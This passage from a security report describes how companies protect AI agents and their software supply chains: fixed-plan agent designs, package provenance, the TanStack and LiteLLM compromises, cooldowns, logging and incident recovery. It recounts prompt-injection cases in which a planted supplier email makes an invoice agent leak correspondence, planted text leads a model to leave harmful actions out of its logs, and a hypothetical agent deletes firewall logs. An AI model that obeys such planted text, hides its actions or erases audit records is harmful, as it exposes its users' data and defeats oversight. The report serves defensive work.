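The usual objection is that an agent restricted this much is no longer useful. The security firm Sophos argues in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the abilities people want from agents are the dangerous ones, and that pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be effective. OpenAI says that controls which obstruct legitimate work can drive staff to tools with less oversight. Staff could then leave the protected agent unused and rely on unprotected ones that the security team doesn't know about.

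Companies use the simpler limits. Chen and colleagues report that businesses increasingly restrict browsing agents to approved sites. Microsoft's payables agent lets employees review invoices before it reads them. ChatGPT Atlas launched with a "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without the user's accounts, and Willison was already running coding agents that way. People bought or adopted these products with the limits in place, so limits do not necessarily make an agent worthless.

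The evidence for CaMeL and ROPE comes from benchmarks. Neither Peters-Gill's team nor Ma's reports a trial in a working business, where refusals would frustrate employees. ROPE also relies on mail, finance and other systems to pass along reliable information about who wrote each item, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that existing platforms do this unevenly. Adopting either design today would require considerable engineering.

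How much the restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness depends on whether someone can state its steps in advance. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely limit an email assistant, because strangers' messages should seldom decide what it does next. A fixed plan would not suit a request such as "do whatever John's email asks", but agents struggle with those requests anyway. Ma and colleagues tested four models on the eight such requests in AgentDyn and found three that no model could complete under any conditions.

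The manufacturer's clerks could reasonably have both kinds of agent. The one that schedules payments would follow a fixed program and pass anything unusual to a person. The other could read widely and answer open-ended questions, but would have no payment tool or access to the accounts mailbox. When the payment agent refuses an honest invoice, a clerk loses a few minutes, which is far less harmful than a £50,000 transfer to the wrong account.

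## Checking components, detecting compromise and recovering

A fixed program protects the payment agent against planted text, but a malicious package on the agent's host could copy the mail and finance tokens without involving the model. The manufacturer therefore needs to check components before installing them. Some malicious ones will still get through, so it also needs to detect them and get the attacker out.

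### What a check can establish

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically make a different file with the same hash. If the manufacturer pins a package to a hash, its build stops whenever the downloaded file differs from the one it approved. This check doesn't show whether the file was safe to approve.

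A digital signature identifies the publisher, who creates it with a private key. Anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The stranger who uploaded postmark-mcp, the fake email tool server, could not have produced Postmark's signature. Signatures don't protect against an attacker who controls the publisher's own systems.

A provenance record, also called an attestation, is a statement signed by the build service that names the source repository a file was built from and the workflow, the script that ran the build. In March 2026 attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to the registry. They could not have produced a record from LiteLLM's own pipeline, so customers who required one would have rejected those versions.

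None of these checks shows that the code is safe to run. To assess that, a company has to scan the component, test it or have someone read its code, and those methods also miss problems.

| What the company wants to know | How it checks | An attack that would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file we approved? | Hash | The Amazon Q extension with the planted prompt, if the company had approved that version |
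| Who published it? | Signature | LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 |
| How did they build it? | Provenance record | The TanStack packages of May 2026 |
| Is it safe to run? | Scanning, testing, review | The skills that Trail of Bits got past marketplace scanners |

### Malicious packages with genuine records

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious files, all with valid provenance, across 42 of its packages. SLSA (2026), the project that sets graded standards for build security, explains how the attacker did this.

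The attacker copied a TanStack repository and proposed a code change from the copy. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from such proposals with the repository's permissions, which let the attacker's code put altered packages into a shared cache. When the release workflow later loaded those packages, they read its short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the malware. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

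The attacker's code was running inside TanStack's build, and the provenance records for that build correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A customer who compared the records with the expected values would have found no discrepancy.

The SLSA project argues that a build service meeting its Level 3 would have prevented the attack, because at that level one build cannot alter another's cache or reach the signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The project is defending its own standard, but its argument is sound for this attack, which depended on the shared cache. The attack on Cline also used a shared cache. GitHub (2026) has since restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to change caches that other workflows use.

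Isolating the build doesn't help when malicious code is already in the source, because the build will package that code too. On 4 August 2026, a commit to the main branch of the keyv project added code that stole credentials during installation. Raj (2026) of the security firm Endor Labs reported that the project's legitimate pipeline then published the code with valid signatures and provenance. Keyv and two related packages had more than 500 million weekly downloads combined.

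Customers can sometimes block more malicious packages by setting stricter provenance rules. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* examines the compromise of more than 30 Red Hat packages on 1 June 2026. The attacker used a maintainer's account to put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, and npm accepted the packages it built. A rule accepting only builds from the main branch could have blocked them, but it would have let the TanStack and keyv packages through.

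### Short-lived credentials and the npm Trusted Publishing flaw

The attackers behind Cline's unauthorised release and LiteLLM's March versions used publishing tokens that stayed valid until someone revoked them. npm's alternative, Trusted Publishing, has been generally available since July 2025. A maintainer registers the GitHub repository and workflow that may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. The project no longer has to store a publishing token that someone could steal and use months later. TanStack's attacker got around this protection by using the short-lived credential during the build.

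The system that decided who could publish also had a flaw. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes research on it by the firm Bloom Security. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm checked only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Anyone who registered it and added a workflow file with the right filename could then publish new versions of the maintainer's package.

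The attacker didn't need to steal anything, and the malicious version would carry a valid provenance record for the attacker's repository. Since that repository had the maintainer's old name, a customer who checked the name might not notice the change. The same weakness affected abandoned Hugging Face accounts and the expired domain on Salesforce's permitted list.

Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages and carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the registered repository had never published a version of the package, because npm tied the package to the permanent number after a successful release. Most of the exposed packages were fairly obscure. Together, the exposed packages had just over a million downloads a month, or about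 700 each on average, although one inside a company's software would be enough for an attacker.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes from it. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older registrations to permanent numbers. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw.

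Going back to long-lived tokens because of this flaw would be a mistake. Criminals had repeatedly stolen such tokens, whereas the flaw affected a limited set of packages and GitHub could fix it centrally. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) also announced limits on token lifetimes and the end of npm's oldest token type.

Maintainers can add staged publishing, which holds a new version until a person approves it with a second login factor. The token stolen from TanStack's build would not have been enough to pass that check. But staged publishing is optional, maintainers have adopted npm's strongest protections unevenly (InfoQ, 2026), and customers cannot turn them on for their suppliers.

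### Knowing what is installed

When news of LiteLLM's malicious October release broke, companies had to work out whether they were running version 1.107.0. A software bill of materials lists every component in a system, including the ones that other components bring in. It can reduce that search from days to minutes, though it doesn't prevent attacks.

For an AI workload, the list should also cover models, chat templates, tool servers and skills. The manufacturer would record each one's version, hash, source, approver and the credentials it can reach. A hosted model or tool server has no file to hash, so the manufacturer can record only its address, its maker and a hash of its tool descriptions. The credentials are the most tedious field to fill in and the most useful during an incident.

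An internal registry is a company's own store of approved components. If build machines and agents can install only from this store, an attempt to install a package whose name a model invented will fail, even if an attacker has registered that name publicly. An attacker also can't replace a model by taking over its publisher's old Hugging Face name. But the registry would still have supplied the malicious Amazon Q extension if someone had approved that version, because it came from Amazon.

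Agents make such a store more valuable because they install packages that no employee chose. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and up to 350 on a developer's. It also gives a figure of two to three installations a day for developer machines, which would be fewer than 100 a month unless Bloom means two to three per agent. Bloom also has a commercial interest because it blocks such installations for customers. Even the lowest figure is more than most security teams could review by hand.

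The company must then protect the setting that points machines to the registry, because a malicious skill could redirect downloads, as one did in a Trail of Bits test.

For tool servers, Invariant Labs recommends checking a hash of each description to detect changes. A change can also trigger a new request for approval, ideally showing the old and new text side by side. This would catch a rug pull, where a description turns malicious after approval. It would miss a description that was malicious from the start, and it would have missed postmark-mcp, whose maker changed the code rather than the description. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn more generally that attackers can exploit outdated approvals in systems that check permissions only at start-up.

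### Waiting before adopting a release

LiteLLM's October release was on PyPI for less than two hours. A company that never installs a version on its first day would have avoided both that release and the March versions without examining any code. Datadog found in its 2026 survey that half of the organisations it covered had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. In one incident, the poisoned versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen related packages were live for roughly two hours. Because the review covers famous attacks on popular packages, it probably overstates how quickly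 people find malware in obscure ones.

Waiting before installing a new release does not protect against malware that stays hidden longer than the wait. GitHub lists dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems as examples. Whether a wait helps against a compromised build system depends on how easily the malware is noticed. LiteLLM's build system was compromised in October, and a wait would still have worked. A short wait might not have helped with postmark-mcp, which sent every email correctly but added one hidden recipient.

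Waiting to install new releases can delay the discovery of malware if everyone does it. A crash on a user's computer exposed the March LiteLLM malware, and that crash would have come three days later if every user had waited three days. Security firms still scan new releases as they appear, but they have to do more of the work as more companies wait. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* correctly says that waiting provides time but cannot establish that a release is safe, though Sonatype sells tools that assess releases.

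Delaying an update also prolongs exposure when the new version fixes a flaw, as it did for Flowise. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, which is a sensible compromise as long as the maintainer has labelled the fix as a security update.

Few projects had chosen to wait before the default changed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a wait by the end of April. Of the settings with a general delay, 64 per cent used seven days. The researchers excluded one further repository because its owner had mistyped the setting's name, so the setting had no effect. They did not measure whether waiting prevented any attacks.

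Dependabot's wait also covers only updates it proposes. If the manufacturer's build instructions specify the newest version of LiteLLM, the build will fetch that version even if it was published a minute ago. The company would also need to pin its versions or set a minimum age in the package installer.

### What to log and what to look for

Suppose the manufacturer discovers that its old invoice assistant emailed last month's correspondence to a stranger. A log of tool calls would show the message and when it was sent. The instruction to send it was in a supplier's email, so an investigator would also need the text the model had read to explain what happened. To find out what else the attacker could have done, they would need to know which credential the assistant used.

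A useful record of one request therefore includes the clerk's identity and message, each outside document with its source, every tool call with its full inputs and result, the account that made the call, and the version of each component. The host has to write this record because planted text can make the model leave out its harmful actions, as in the Azure DevOps attack.

The agent must not be able to change the log either. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical update agent with broad access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Sending log entries immediately to a separate system that accepts additions but not deletions would preserve them.

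Some warning signs can be recognized without any knowledge of AI. A token may be used from an unfamiliar internet address, or a server may contact a domain it has never used. SLSA points out that the workflow runs behind TanStack's malicious releases failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they ran. An alert for that combination could have shortened the attack by hours.

The best sign that an agent has been compromised is often a mismatch between the request and the action. For example, it would be abnormal for an assistant to send out a month of correspondence while checking one invoice, even if it normally sends email. Software that only compares an agent's actions with its past behaviour could miss this if the assistant sends long emails every day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not detect an attacker who uses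 a trusted agent's identity.

Other attacks look normal in the agent's log. An inflated payment, for example, is noticeable only when compared with the purchase record. With postmark-mcp, the agent's log would have shown only the intended recipient, while the mail service's log showed the extra one. Comparing the two logs would have exposed the theft.

Such detailed logs are valuable to attackers because they contain suppliers' prices, employees' questions and any passwords pasted into messages. The logs also preserve planted instructions, which could mislead an AI tool that a security team uses to read them.

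The manufacturer can remove known keys before it stores a record, restrict who can open the full text and delete that text sooner than the list of tool calls. But if it deletes the text too soon, the text may be gone when investigators need it. LiteLLM's attacker spent 11 days inside the company's systems before publishing malware, and a false memory can affect an agent weeks after the agent read the document that caused it. Keeping the full text for 30 days would cover the 11-day delay but might not cover the delay before a false memory has an effect.

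### Recovering in the right order

If the manufacturer finds LiteLLM 1.107.0 on its gateway server, its staff should first disconnect the server and stop the agents that depend on it, along with any scheduled jobs that would restart them. They should also copy the disk and logs before wiping the machine, because they will need to know what the malware could read.

Stolen tokens still work from anywhere after the server is stopped. The next step is to revoke the tokens the agents use for mail and finance, and to check that the services have ended any sessions opened with them. Some services now make revocation quicker. For example, GitHub added a feature in June 2026 that lets an enterprise revoke all of one user's credentials at once.

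The staff then rotate every key the component could read, disabling the old key and creating a new one. After a self-spreading attack on npm packages in 2025, Christopher Cullen of the CERT Coordination Center advised developers to immediately rotate all credentials that might have been exposed. For the manufacturer, the list includes the keys for both model providers, the gateway's database password and any other credentials on the server, whether or not LiteLLM used them. If the attacker could read documents, the list also includes any passwords in them, as customers of Drift discovered.

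New keys should go only to a clean system, because the malware on the old server can steal them too. But staff should disable the old keys before they start rebuilding, even though this delays invoices by a day.

After a prompt injection, the company also has to remove the planted text. This means deleting the forged email, any copy in the search index, and any notes the assistant saved based on it. If it is impossible to tell which notes are affected, the safest course is to restore the assistant's memory from a backup made before the email arrived. Staff should also review what the assistant did in the meantime, such as payments it scheduled or records it changed, because removing the text does not undo those actions.

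Finally, the manufacturer builds a new server from software versions it approved before the attack and checks their hashes. Just uninstalling LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the old server would be risky, because the malware fetched new code every hour and could have installed something else. The agents should restart only after this rebuild, preferably with payments switched off until someone has watched them handle a few invoices.

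### Why one missed key matters

At Trivy, LiteLLM and Cline, attackers used credentials that the developers had failed to disable in an earlier clean-up.

Small error rates add up quickly. If a company has 40 exposed keys and handles each correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is

$$1-0.98^{40}\approx 0.55$$

or 55 per cent. One may be enough, because an attacker can use it to find others, as LiteLLM's attacker did with the master key.

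When companies miss a key during rotation, it may be because nobody knows which programs use it and disabling it might stop something important. An inventory that records credentials makes rotation easier. Staff can also try each old key afterward and confirm that the service rejects it. That test takes seconds and would have revealed the mistakes at LiteLLM and Cline.

### What official guidance recommends

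The UK's NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA) have signed two international guides from 2026 that are relevant to these decisions. The March guide on AI supply chains has eight signatories, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not sign it, but it helped write the guide to agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners released on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

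According to TechInformed, the March guide divides an AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. These categories are a good outline for a bill of materials, though a company would have to decide where skills and tool descriptions belong. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the revision added advice to quarantine and test AI data before fully adopting it. The NSA has also issued a sheet on MCP security, which it lists under 20 May.

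OWASP also treats outside components as a source of risk. Its list of ten risks for agentic applications has separate entries for supply-chain compromise and poisoned memory. The May guide also recommends that organisations manage AI security within their existing security programmes. This fits the evidence that most known incidents began with ordinary failures.

The guidance differs on how much a company should decide for itself. The March guide, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, leaves each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment. The May guide recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work. David C of the NCSC would instead judge each use by the risk that remains after safeguards. The invoice assistant's payment tool would exceed the May guide's limit, but David C might accept it if the finance system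 blocked large or unusual payments.

The evidence behind the advice varies as well. The May guide illustrates its risks with hypothetical scenarios and acknowledges that the relevant standards and security tools are immature. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done more direct testing with hijacked agents, but its experiments concern prompt injection, so they offer little help in choosing between, say, a waiting period and an internal registry. The incidents are better evidence for that choice than the guides.
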